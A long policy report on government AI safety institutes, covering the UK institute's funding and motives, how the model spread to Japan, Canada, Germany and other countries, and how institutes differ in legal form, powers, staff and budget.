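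When Canada's deputy prime minister, Chrystia Freeland, announced her country's institute, she said the success of the AI investments depended on safe and responsible use (Government of Canada, *Remarks by the Deputy Prime Minister on securing Canada’s AI advantage*, 2024). HM Treasury likewise expects the October 2026 security measures to give investors confidence and encourage adoption. British ministers have also seen trust as something to sell, announcing plans to "corner a new AI trust industry" (UK government, *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels*).

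For this argument to work, people must distrust AI, their distrust must keep them from using it, and the institute must reduce that distrust. Ministers support the first claim mostly with their own impressions of the public mood. In March 2026, Reeves acknowledged widespread anxiety about AI, and Narayan said in October that people were worried about their jobs and their children's future. A poll could measure that anxiety, but high anxiety would not prove that people were avoiding AI, since many use technologies they dislike. To test the last claim, a pollster would have to find out whether people distrust AI less after learning about the institute's work.

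There is reason to doubt that the institute would increase public trust in AI. It does not address the worry about jobs that Narayan described, and Healey's plan contains a separate £10 million a year for studying how AI will change work. Nor does it judge bias or freedom of speech, as Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, stressed in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. It can reassure people only about the dangers it tests for, and only when the results are reassuring. Its jailbreak results in 2024, for example, were a good reason to trust public models less. Honest testing should make public trust more accurate, but a minister who wants faster adoption needs the public to trust AI more.

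Tarek Nseir, co-founder of the company Valliance, welcomed the Budget's focus on safety but told Koopman that businesses needed clearer guidance. A hospital or bank considering an AI agent will want to know who pays if it causes a breach. The government plans to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches, and the answer may do more to encourage adoption than another round of model tests.

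### Influence over models built abroad

When the Chancellor's plan came out, Narayan said, "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas." Liz Kendall, technology secretary under Starmer, had made a similar case at a London defence think tank. She warned that countries that fail to master AI risk losing control over their own security, according to the UK government's *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*.

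Britain could try to build its own frontier models, but Narayan's remarks about energy and data centres suggest it is far from being able to. It can also invest in smaller companies through the Sovereign AI Fund, or make itself useful to the foreign companies at the frontier, for example through an institute that finds faults in their models. In return, British officials see some models early and have technical evidence to bring to negotiations over standards. *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg* called the institute a "huge advantage" and said Britain was uniquely placed to set standards for how AI is used.

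Burnham's government hopes to use that advantage in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Burnham has promised a new global code for AI, and Narayan wants the institute to have a significant role in shaping the technical standards. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) also describes the presidency as an opportunity for Britain to lead on global guardrails, but argues that Britain needs the support of the United States and China.

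The White House's request in September 2026 to withhold new models supports that caution, because Britain could not use the institute's expertise to overrule it. The value of British testing may have contributed to the reported reversal in October, but Britain still depended on Washington's decision.

The Chancellor's plan creates a similar dependence. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, which could exceed the £165 million of public money for the whole biosecurity initiative. The credits benefit the laboratory and suggest that the companies value working with Britain. But they also leave a project meant to strengthen British security dependent on American suppliers, which makes it harder for the government to confront those suppliers over safety.

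### National security

Kyle told the Munich conference in February 2025 that the institute was studying whether AI could help people develop chemical and biological weapons. In a statement to the UK Parliament, he linked this work to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, saying that none of the promised prosperity was possible unless the government could mitigate the risks.

Events in 2026 made this argument easier to believe. Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's maker, across major operating systems. Some had gone unnoticed for over two decades. In the UK government's *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026), the minister said that the UK institute had tested Mythos. He argued that government has classified intelligence about threats, which industry cannot replicate. This advantage, which government also has over universities,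 is a stronger reason for a state laboratory than the general case for public funding.

The timing of the new funding is also consistent with a security motive. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the extra £120 million to growing concern after OpenAI and Anthropic models were involved in security incidents during testing. Narayan had already warned that a breach of British cyber defences was "likely, if not inevitable".

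Yet the institute receives only £120 million of the £415 million for security in the October plan. Most of the rest is for finding biological threats, repairing weaknesses and defending networks. This division makes sense if attacks are likely, because testing can reveal a dangerous capability but cannot fix a hospital's computers. The same AI capabilities can help with repairs, and government pilots had found and fixed over a thousand potential cyber weaknesses by October, according to Carrillo. The security motive therefore explains the plan as a whole better than it explains the institute's part in it.

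This explanation also fits Britain better than Canada. Trudeau's office said in 2024 that the Canadian institute would help protect against risks from advanced or "nefarious" AI systems, including risks to specific communities. That description covers security but is broad enough to include many other concerns.

### Support for growth, political cover or a distraction

Officials describe safety spending as support for growth. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI scientist, agreed when Canada's institute opened, saying that safety research would both reduce risks and help countries reap the economic benefits. A rough calculation shows why a finance minister might accept this. The UK institute's £360 million in funding (£240 million plus an additional £120 million) is about 0.26% of the £140 billion in extra output that Reeves hoped for. If the institute's work raised the chance of achieving that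 output by 0.26 percentage points, for example by preventing an accident that turned the public against AI, the expected gain would match the cost.

The calculation favors the institute because it treats extra output as if it were government revenue. If the institute's warnings instead scared off enough users to lower the chance by the same small amount, the country would lose as much as it spent on the institute. Nobody knows either probability well enough to tell from these figures whether the institute is worth funding.

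A more cynical explanation is that a small safety budget helps protect ministers from criticism for promoting AI. Canada's 2% is consistent with this, and so is the decision by Kyle's department in February 2025 to rename the UK institute while announcing a partnership with Anthropic. In the UK government press release, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he looked forward to exploring how Claude could help British agencies improve public services, and promised to keep working with the institute. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* described the partnership as closer to a memorandum of understanding, with no firm projects. Even so, the department that oversees the institute was courting Anthropic, a company the institute tests, as a possible supplier.

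This conflict of interest does not prove that the testing is for show. A government that wanted only to appear careful could have spent much less than £360 million, and it probably would not have hired a hundred specialists who might embarrass its partners. Better evidence that the testing matters would be a case in which the institute's findings led ministers to delay a purchase or oppose a release that they had wanted. As long as the institute can only advise, ministers can ignore inconvenient findings.

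Others may worry that safety work takes money and talent away from growth. In Canada the money is too small to matter much, since moving the institute's entire C$50 million into computing would have increased the computing budget by only 2.5%. Britain's £240 million is larger, nearly half the maximum funding for the Sovereign AI Unit. The British institute's researchers could also probably find work at the companies the government wants to support. But the institute places little burden on business because it cannot compel anyone. The power to block a release would make it harder to dismiss the institute as cover for promoting AI, but would also strengthen the complaint that it holds back growth.

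Breese describes a different trade-off, between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with harms that AI already causes, such as damage to mental health and a false intelligence report that could have led to military escalation. Narayan has answered such concerns by pointing to a ban on using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent. Ministers could ban this use because they already knew whom it harmed and how, so they had much less need for a laboratory to test what the models could do.

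## How the model spread, and why most adopters are democracies

Between February 2024 and August 2026, eight more countries followed Britain and the United States in setting up institutes: Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea, India, France, Australia and Germany. At least one major index rates all eight as democracies, and six of them are military allies of the United States. Either democracy or alliance with the United States could therefore explain most of the adopters. The most useful evidence comes from countries that are democracies or US allies but not both, and from democratic allies that have no institute.

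### From Tokyo to Berlin

| Country | Announced | Operating | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | December 2023 | 14 February 2024 | The Bletchley summit and the G7's Hiroshima AI Process |
| Canada | April 2024 | 12 November 2024 | The AI package in the 2024 federal budget |
| South Korea | May 2024 | 27 November 2024 | The Seoul summit, which it hosted |
| Singapore | 22 May 2024 | 22 May 2024, in a centre dating from 2022 | The Seoul summit |
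| India | 30 January 2025 | No single opening date | The approach of the Paris summit, which it co-chaired |
| France | 31 January 2025 | 2025, through existing agencies | The Paris summit, which it hosted |
| Australia | 25 November 2025 | Early 2026 | Its promise at Seoul and British advice |
| Germany | 8 June 2026 | By early August 2026 | Its promise at Seoul and British tests of Anthropic's Mythos |

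Japan moved first. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced an institute a month after Bletchley, and it opened on 14 February 2024, according to the economy ministry's release *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (METI, 2024). The Japan AI Safety Institute (2025) attributes its founding to both Bletchley and the Hiroshima AI Process, through which the G7 had agreed on principles and a code of conduct for AI developers.

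The Seoul summit of May 2024 turned a few national projects into a joint commitment. On 21 May, the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the European Union signed a statement of intent on AI safety science. India Education Diary's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* reproduces the announcement, which describes a network of public bodies "similar to the UK's AI Safety Institute". The next day, Singapore's media and technology regulator named an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University as the country's institute, according to the university's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024).

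India and France announced their institutes a day apart, less than two weeks before the Paris summit of February 2025. Australia and Germany acted much later, though both had signed at Seoul. After signing, Australia took 18 months to announce an institute and Germany took two years to decide on one.

The idea is now spreading below the national level too. In November 2026, the state of New York launched a research centre at Binghamton University to test frontier systems independently (Daws, 2026, *New York launches frontier AI centre at SUNY Binghamton*).

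### Why published lists disagree

Sources disagree on how many countries have institutes, and which ones. In November 2025, Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* counted seven institutes after Britain's. Six months later, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* listed eight, adding Australia and China but leaving out South Korea, whose institute had been open for 18 months. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, names Germany, Brazil, Israel and China among the countries that founded institutes later, and does not mention India. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the number at ten besides Britain and the United States.

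Some of these differences are oversights, but most arise because there is no settled definition of an institute. One open question is whether an announced institute counts. Kore and Dhawan separate institutes in full operation from those that governments have only announced, and from countries that joined the Network without founding an institute. Brazil announced an institute at the Paris summit with a focus on environmental applications, which is quite different from testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Kenya helped found the Network, which does not by itself mean it has a working institute, though Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* mentions a Kenyan plan for one.

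The EU's AI Office is another disputed case. Digital Watch counts it as an AI safety institute because of its safety unit, which meets foreign institutes on the EU's behalf. The Centre for Future Generations argues in *The global AI safety institute network, explained* that the office is not one. The European Commission designed the office to enforce the AI Act and later gave it an institute's duties.

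Dates vary for similar reasons. The Centre for Future Generations dates Singapore's institute to June 2022, when the Digital Trust Centre opened, and France's to July 2024, when two research bodies started an AI evaluation centre. The French government announced its present national institute in January 2025. Germany's institute has three possible founding dates, all in the summer of 2026. The National Security Council decided to create it on 8 June, a start-up unit was at work by early August, and the formal announcement came on 31 August, according to Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*. why.berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026) reported the opening the next day.

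Ten national bodies have begun work, counting the two founders and the eight in the table but not the EU office or China's association. India is the borderline case because it spreads the work among universities and other partners instead of running a central laboratory.

### How the policy travelled

In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (2008), Shipan and Volden tracked antismoking policies in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000 and found that the policies spread through four mechanisms. Cities learned from earlier adopters, competed with their neighbours, imitated larger cities and yielded to pressure from state governments. The first three apply easily to AI safety institutes. Nobody could force a country to set one up, but a public promise at a summit creates a milder pressure.

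**Learning** means copying a policy because it has worked elsewhere. Germany is an example. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos but withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. The New York Times reports that the UK institute was the only government body outside the United States with access, and the institute's findings came out six days after the announcement. Its researchers later found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network far faster than a skilled human hacker, who would need about 20 hours.

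By the end of April, Liz Kendall, then the UK's technology secretary, was telling reporters that many countries wanted to learn from the British institute, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). On 7 May, a letter now in the German parliament's lobby register, *Europäische KI-Cybersouveränität* (2026), cited the British tests as grounds for urgent action. Germany's National Security Council approved an AI safety institute a month later. The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute* quotes the industry group Bitkom describing the new body as explicitly modelled on the British one.

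The British results are the best available explanation for the timing of Germany's decision, because Germany had made its promise two years earlier and had not yet acted on it. But officials may have been preparing the decision for months, so the order of events does not prove that Mythos changed their minds.

Australia learned from the UK through personal contact. In 2025 Jade Leung, the UK institute's chief technology officer, travelled there to meet government leaders, and Australia announced its own institute that November. Olivia Shen of the United States Studies Centre in Sydney told The New York Times that the British institute had become a template. Shen helped to organise the trip, so she has some interest in thinking that it mattered, but the timing is consistent with its having influenced Australia's decision.

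Britain kept helping Australia after the Australian institute was set up. In May 2026 the two governments signed a memorandum under which their institutes will share findings about AI capabilities, research new risks together and develop good practice in testing, according to ADS's *UK and Australia pact to address fast-moving AI security risks* (2026). ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* adds that the agreement provides for staff exchanges. Britain had already made a similar arrangement with Singapore, covering research, testing frameworks, international norms and knowledge sharing between the two institutes, according to GovInsider's *Singapore and UK governments partner on AI safety efforts*. With such help, a new institute can start from tests that already work and needs fewer of the specialists that every institute struggles to hire.

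Japan drew on American as well as British work. It took the idea of an institute partly from the Bletchley summit, but much of its institute's early work resembled that of a standards body. The institute spent part of its first year translating the American standards agency's framework for managing AI risk and publishing two detailed comparisons between that framework and Japan's own guidelines for business.

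**Imitation** means copying a policy because respected peers have it, whatever its results. Information Age, a technology magazine, reported that Australia would "follow in the footsteps" of the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and Canada. Bitkom (2026) welcomed Germany's decision, saying that the country was drawing level with Britain, the United States and France. Neither remark is about the institutes' effect on safety.

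Singapore's centre had been working on testing since 2022, and Singapore had already red-teamed a frontier model by the time of the Centre for Future Generations' survey. Giving an old institution a new title can also be a sign of imitation, and Singapore did so within a day of signing the statement. But its officials were applying a fashionable name to work they were already doing, which let them join a new international group with little extra effort.

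Shipan and Volden found that the effect of imitation faded sooner than that of the other mechanisms. If governments had mainly been imitating each other, they should have stopped founding institutes soon after the summits of 2023 and 2024, especially once the British and American governments dropped "safety" from their institutes' names. Australia and Germany founded institutes after those name changes, and both included "safety" in the name.

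**Competition** is harder to document because few ministers admit to it. The Centre for Future Generations attributes the spread partly to each country's wish to shape international rules according to its own vision. The record of the summits supports this. Britain, South Korea, France and India have each hosted one, and each founded an institute at its summit or had announced one by then. A host looks more credible leading a discussion of AI safety if it has its own institute. Being early is not enough, though, as some developers told the centre they worked with the British institute because it did the best work, not because it was first.

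**Promises at summits** explain South Korea's institute best. The country's president announced a plan for it while hosting the Seoul summit, and it opened six months later, the week after the Network's first meeting. Germany took much longer to act on its promise. Pralle and colleagues describe its June 2026 decision as carrying out the commitment it made at Seoul to support the development of institutes and the links between them.

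The wording was loose enough for a country to sign and do very little. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) names Italy and Germany as signatories that were not initial members of the Network. Germany has since founded its institute, but Italy does not appear in any of the lists above and has faced no consequences.

### China's association

China presented its counterpart to the AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, at an event alongside the Paris summit in February 2025. The association brings together existing universities, state-backed laboratories and government think tanks, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its best-known figures include the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the policy scholar Xue Lan and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. Its Chinese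 name uses "research network" instead of "association" and puts "development" before "safety".

In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found that the Chinese institute's main function was to represent China in international discussions, including those with foreign institutes. It also gave its members a way to advise the government and coordinate research. Unlike the UK institute, it did not have a large central staff testing models before release, although some of its members ran their own evaluations.

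The Chinese state had less need for such a laboratory. Since August 2023, companies offering the Chinese public generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to undergo security assessments and register their algorithms with the authorities. Those checks deal largely with politically forbidden content, so they are a poor substitute for testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. But they already allowed Chinese officials to demand information that British officials had to request.

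China lacked a counterpart to the new foreign institutes, and the association filled that gap. Competition and imitation both seem to have spread the model beyond democracies, even though China remains outside the Network.

### Who counts as a democracy

The Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index scores 167 countries and territories on elections, civil liberties, the functioning of government, political participation and political culture. The 2024 edition rates Britain, Japan, Canada, Australia and Germany as full democracies. It rates the United States, France, South Korea, India and Singapore as "flawed democracies", meaning they have free elections but weaknesses in other areas.

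All ten countries with institutes are therefore among the 71 that the index counts as democracies of either kind:

10 ÷ 71 = 0.14, or 14%

Of the other 96 countries and territories, only China (about 1%) has a counterpart. Democracies have been far more likely to found an institute, but six out of seven have not founded one. Norway, New Zealand and Sweden took the top three places in the index, but none of them appears in the published lists.

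The ratings of India and Singapore are open to dispute. Singapore holds regular elections, but one party has governed since 1959 and the state restricts protest and the press. In India, power changes hands at elections, but critics point to pressure on journalists, minorities and civil society. Freedom House, an American non-profit, rated both countries "partly free" in its 2025 report. The V-Dem Institute in Sweden went further that year and classed both as electoral autocracies, which hold multiparty elections without the freedoms needed to make them fair.

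This matters because India and Singapore are also the only adopters, apart from the United States itself, without a defence treaty with the United States. The Economist Intelligence Unit rates both as democracies, which favours regime type over alliance as the explanation for adoption. V-Dem rates neither as a democracy, so by its ratings every other adopter is both a democracy and an ally. The list of adopters then cannot show which of the two explains adoption, and only evidence from countries without institutes can help.

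| Country | Democracy Index 2024 | Tie to the United States | Signed at Seoul | Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Flawed democracy | Security partner, no defence treaty | Yes | Yes |
| India | Flawed democracy | Security partner, no defence treaty | No | Yes |
| Italy | Flawed democracy | NATO ally | Yes | Not in published lists |
| New Zealand | Full democracy | Intelligence partner | No | Not in published lists |
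| Kenya | Hybrid regime | Major non-NATO ally since 2024 | No | Network member without one |
| United Arab Emirates | Authoritarian | Defence partner | No | Not in published lists |
| China | Authoritarian | Rival | No | Association of existing bodies |

### Do voters demand institutes?

Elected governments have to worry about what the public will blame them for. Narayan said in his October 2026 speech that the British public was right to expect the government to take AI's risks seriously. Democracies also have elections to protect. When Canada's government launched its institute, it listed election interference, disinformation and cyberattacks among the dangers.

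The timing of the announcements, however, suggests that voters were not the main force. None of the eight later founders announced an institute in the six months before a national election, when votes were at stake. Sunak lost office eight months after opening the UK institute, and his opponents kept it, which suggests that it owed more to support among officials in both main parties than to popular demand. People outside the ten countries with institutes also worry about AI, and the best-rated democracies, where voters should have the most influence, have not founded any.

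Another argument is that an institute suits the way democracies divide power. A government that cannot easily order a company to open its laboratory has good reason to build a body that companies will cooperate with. Sunak told The New York Times that checking the companies' homework was "the job of democratic institutions". The argument explains why China's counterpart looks different, since Beijing already had compulsory checks. It explains less about the EU, which has legal powers and still wanted an evaluation unit, or about the many democracies that have neither such powers nor such a unit.

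A democratic government also does not guarantee an independent institute. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the American body, by then called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were reporting informally to a White House office. Voters can remove a president, but they will struggle to judge instructions that leave no public record.

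### Wealth and a home industry

Kore and Dhawan observe that institutes are concentrated in Western countries and high-income countries in Asia. Testing frontier models requires scarce specialists and a great deal of computing power, so Kenya's difficulty is easy to understand. But income per person does not explain why India has an institute while Norway and New Zealand do not. Small population alone does not explain those two absences either, because Singapore has about as many people as each of them.

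The total size of a country's economy is a better predictor of whether it has an institute. By the World Bank's figures for 2024, the nine largest economies were the United States, China, Germany, Japan, India, Britain, France, Italy and Canada. All of them except Italy have an institute or, in China's case, a counterpart. A country with a large economy can pay for an institute more easily. It also has more to lose from an AI accident and a better chance of influencing the rules, as the theory of alliances would predict. Size explains both India and China, which neither democracy nor alliance can, but it does not explain Singapore, whose economy is much smaller than those of several countries that have done nothing.

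A government with a domestic AI industry to protect might want its own experts, or might prefer not to examine the industry too closely. The United States, Britain, France, Canada and China all have well-known developers, but Australia founded an institute without having a frontier developer. The United Arab Emirates has money, close ties to Washington and a government laboratory that built the Falcon family of language models, and it signed the Bletchley Declaration. It was still not among the early adopters, which suggests that wealth and industry are not enough.

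Foreign companies can matter too. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026), an entry in the German lobby register, stated that the company supported a German institute and was contributing its experience from abroad. The entry came two months after the National Security Council's decision, so it is not evidence that OpenAI caused the decision, but it does show that at least one leading developer thinks such institutes should be encouraged. Developers may well prefer these institutes to regulators because the institutes, unlike regulators, need their consent to run tests.

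### Alliance or regime type

Alliance has a slightly better record than democracy as a predictor. The United States has 36 treaty allies if one counts the other 31 members of NATO together with Japan, South Korea, Australia, the Philippines and Thailand, and leaves out the old Latin American defence pact. Seven of them have institutes:

7 ÷ 36 = 0.19, or 19%

The comparable figure for democracies other than the United States is 9 out of 70, or 13%. The gap would close if five more democracies outside the alliance founded institutes. Belonging to the alliance also doesn't guarantee that a country has an institute, since 27 of NATO's 31 members besides the United States have none.

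The way the policy spread is stronger evidence for alliance as the explanation. Britain gave its closest help to Australia, its partner in the Five Eyes intelligence group, whose other members are the United States, Canada and New Zealand. CEPA quotes Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the UK institute, describing its American partnership as "very robust" and built on the same group. Kendall named France, Germany and Canada as the "middle powers" with which Britain wanted to work on AI security, a field that the United States and China dominate. Officials who already share intelligence can pass on test results and lend one another staff without first deciding whether to trust each other. There is no comparable evidence that voters prompted the creation of an institute in any of the eight later cases.

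New Zealand shows the limits of this argument. It belongs to the Five Eyes, is rich, and ranks second in the Democracy Index, but it was not one of the ten countries that signed the statement at Seoul. Nine of those ten now have institutes. The statement cannot explain all nine, because Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore already had a body in place or ready to rename, and Canada had set aside the money. Of the other five signatories (South Korea, France, Australia, Germany and Italy), four have since founded an institute.

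Having been in that small group therefore predicts whether a country has an institute much better than being an American ally or a democracy does. This is partly because the hosts invited governments that were already interested. But the promise also had its own effect, at least in Germany, where a new government carried out what its predecessor had signed.

The guest list reflected alliances, since it consisted of the G7 and three friendly countries in Asia and the Pacific. Alliances therefore explain who adopted the model better than regime type does, with India as the main exception. Regime type better explains why China, which had other ways to supervise its companies, chose an association that could represent it abroad over a laboratory that tests models at home. It may also explain the absence of the United Arab Emirates, but that is only one case, and an invitation to the next such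 meeting might be enough for the country to join.

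## How institutes differ in powers, money and staff

Few governments that followed the UK in creating an AI safety institute gave it the same structure. The UK institute is part of a ministry. Other governments put theirs in a standards agency, a university or a national research institute, or divided the work among existing agencies. The European Union gave the work to an office that can also fine companies. These choices affect how fast an institute can hire, how easily ministers can redirect it, and whether a developer will trust it with an unreleased model.

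### Hosts and legal forms

| Form | Examples | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directorate of a ministry | UK | Close to ministers | Ministers can change its tasks at will |
| Unit of a standards agency | United States | Experience in measurement, and working ties with industry | Competes with the agency's other work for money |
| Centre at a university or research institute | Singapore, South Korea | Researchers and equipment already in place | Further from ministers and state secrets |
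| Network of existing bodies | France, India | Quick and cheap to set up | No single team answers for the results |
| Office that also enforces a law | EU AI Office | Can demand information | Developers may volunteer less |

The UK institute is a directorate with no legal existence apart from its ministry, but it has excellent access to the top of government. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), so a worrying test result could reach the prime minister through someone who had helped to build the testing team. But Narayan credited Leung with establishing the government's AI Growth Zones, so the same official was helping to test the technology and to promote it. Leung has since become the institute's vice-chair.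 Its two directors can also contact the prime minister directly, and did so publicly in November with de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

Governments can also reorganise the ministry that houses an institute. By October 2026 Britain had a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which published Narayan's speech on AI security jointly with the Cabinet Office. On 30 November the UK institute's website still listed it under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. A founding statute would keep an institute's tasks fixed through such reorganisations, though it would not prevent them.

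NIST, which hosts US CAISI, is not a regulator, so companies were used to cooperating with it before it had an AI institute. But CAISI has to share NIST's budget, which Congress votes on each year, with laboratories that work on subjects as different as atomic clocks and building materials.

Singapore and South Korea set up their institutes within existing research organisations. Singapore's is at Nanyang Technological University, and South Korea's is at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large state-funded laboratory. These hosts can start work quickly because they already employ researchers, but their staff are less likely to have security clearance, which matters for tests involving pathogens or cyberattacks.

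France's institute is a network of existing organisations, not a new legal entity. It links the national cybersecurity agency, the computing research institute Inria, the national testing laboratory and a government team that analyses digital platforms, and two government offices steer them. India's version links universities and other partners in a similar way. A network can draw on more kinds of expertise than a new institute could hire. But each member keeps its own budget and priorities, so it may be hard to get them all to drop other work when a developer offers access to a new model for two weeks. The developer may also be reluctant to share secrets with several organisations rather than one.

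### The EU AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The Act lets the Commission demand documents from a provider and evaluate its model, with access to the source code if necessary. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the provider to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these enforcement powers.

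Unlike the UK institute, the office therefore doesn't have to rely on goodwill. But a developer talking to the office's safety specialists knows that the same office could use an embarrassing answer against it. The developer has good reason to send its lawyers along with its engineers, and to disclose little more than the law requires.

Legal powers also have gaps, because the Act's duties apply mainly to models that a company places on the European market. When Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public, it gave access to the UK institute, which had no legal powers, but not to the AI Office. The AI Office could not yet enforce anything, so this is only weak evidence that legal powers discourage developers from giving access. But it shows that a law based on market access can fail to cover a dangerous model that is not on sale.

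The Act leaves another gap on purpose. Pralle and colleagues point out that the Act defines systemic risk by a model's impact on the EU market as a whole, while each member state is responsible for its own national security. A model might make one country's power grid easier to attack without meeting that definition. This is the main argument for a German institute alongside the AI Office.

### Germany builds an institute in stages

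Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to found an institute, before settling its legal form, budget or location. The council was mainly interested in what advanced models meant for German cybersecurity. The institute would also examine whether the country's laws were adequate for a crisis, according to Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026).

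To start quickly, the German government made its institute "virtual", forming a "nucleus" from two agencies that already had relevant staff rather than setting up a new organisation. According to Invest in Berlin, the city's business promotion site, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) handles cybersecurity, and the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA), which regulates telecoms and energy networks, covers safety more broadly. The two agencies are also examining the risk of people losing control of powerful systems. The nucleus was already in contact with the British and French institutes and the AI Office before the formal announcement on 31 August. Rhein-Zeitung's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026) reported the launch that day.

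#### How wide a remit

In the second phase announced in August, the institute would have more staff and cover a wider range of subjects. It would study the opportunities of AI as well as the risks, and pass security findings to businesses and civil society. The government did not specify the exact limits of the institute's remit.

Bitkom, the digital industry association, wants Germany's AI Security Institute to research only systemic threats from frontier models to national security and technological sovereignty, and to leave everything else to others. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) want it to also cover privacy, ethics, human oversight and the use of AI in workplaces, hospitals and public services, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Germany’s AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*.

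The narrow remit is still the better one for a new institute, even though Bitkom's members would benefit from having fewer officials look into their products. Germany already has authorities for data protection and labour law, but nobody whose main job is to find out whether a new model can help someone make a pathogen. Pralle and colleagues would widen the remit in a different direction, to include specialised models that pose comparable dangers. For example, a model trained on genomes might help design a pathogen even though it cannot hold a conversation.

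They also warn against leaving the question open, because a developer deciding whether to share an unreleased model needs to know if it is dealing with scientists or with a body that may later take on regulatory duties.

#### The trouble with the two hosts

BSI and BNetzA, the two agencies at the core of Germany's institute, both have enforcement powers, and BNetzA is central to enforcing the AI Act in Germany. If a developer tells the institute in confidence that its model's safeguards fail under certain conditions, BNetzA might use that information to ask the European Commission to act against the developer. BSI has said that the institute will not do regulatory work, but this may not reassure a company's lawyers when the regulator's own staff are running the tests.

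Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute should give the two agencies only general findings about frontier AI and withhold confidential information about particular developers. This would make developers more willing to cooperate, but if the institute found a serious fault in one company's model, the authorities best placed to act might not hear about it. The government would need a rule for such emergencies, and developers would want to know it before sharing anything.

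In *AI Security Institute* (2026), Bitkom proposes that the digital ministry host the institute, with the Chancellery and the interior and defence ministries involved but one ministry clearly in charge. The association also asks for a law that would eventually give the institute access to classified material, and warns against duplicating the work of BSI and BNetzA.

#### The proposal for a state-owned company

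German law generally forbids organisations that depend on federal money from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees. The rule, called the *Besserstellungsverbot*, is a serious obstacle for an institute competing with Anthropic and OpenAI for staff. An industry report cited by Pralle and colleagues found that pay for AI safety and alignment specialists had risen 45% since 2023.

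They prefer a GmbH, a limited liability company, with the federal government as its only shareholder. KIRA's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a lobby-register entry from a German centre that studies AI risks, recommends the same form. Both proposals use SPRIND, the federal agency for disruptive innovation, as their model. SPRIND is a state-owned company, and its own law, passed in 2023, gives it two unusual freedoms.

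It can decide for itself to pay someone above the federal limit if there are compelling reasons, so it doesn't have to wait for a ministry's approval while a candidate considers other offers. It can also carry over part of its budget from one year to the next, up to 30% of its annual federal allocation. For an institute with €60 million a year, the same rule would cover:

0.30 × €60 million = €18 million

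That money could pay for extra computing if an important model arrived in January instead of December. Under an ordinary annual budget, officials might have to spend it by the end of the year or lose it.

Parliament would have to grant a company both freedoms by law, as it did for SPRIND, and Pralle and colleagues accept that a public-law body might get similar terms. A company would not be very independent, since the government would appoint its director and could give it instructions. The proposal is therefore mainly a way around the rules on pay and budgets. In July 2026 the government told parliament that it could not yet give details of the institute's permanent legal form.

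#### Berlin for now

Several regions wanted the institute. Saarland's premier offered to help with its costs, possibly including rent. Saarbrücken already has a major computer science cluster, with two Max Planck Institutes and a national centre for information security. Bavaria campaigned for Munich, and members of the federal parliament proposed Dresden and Darmstadt. Bonn, where BSI has its headquarters, was another possibility.

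The German government chose Berlin for the first phase to keep the institute close to the ministries, and the UK institute is in London for much the same reason. The choice makes sense if the institute will mainly brief officials at short notice, sometimes using classified material, but it is less obvious if the institute will mainly do research, which depends more on having good colleagues nearby. The location for the second phase is undecided, and Saarland plans to try again to host it.

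### Staff and running costs

The UK institute has about £66 million a year, according to Pralle and colleagues. This fits the £240 million from the 2025 spending review, which comes to £80 million a year over three years or £60 million over four. HM Treasury announced an extra £120 million in October 2026. Spread over three years, that would raise the institute's annual budget by about 60%, to £106 million.

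| Body | Yearly budget | Date and basis |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute | £66 million | 2026, before the extra £120 million |
| German institute | €60 million to at least €75 million | 2026, proposals from outside government |
| Canadian institute | C$10 million | 2024, average of a five-year plan |
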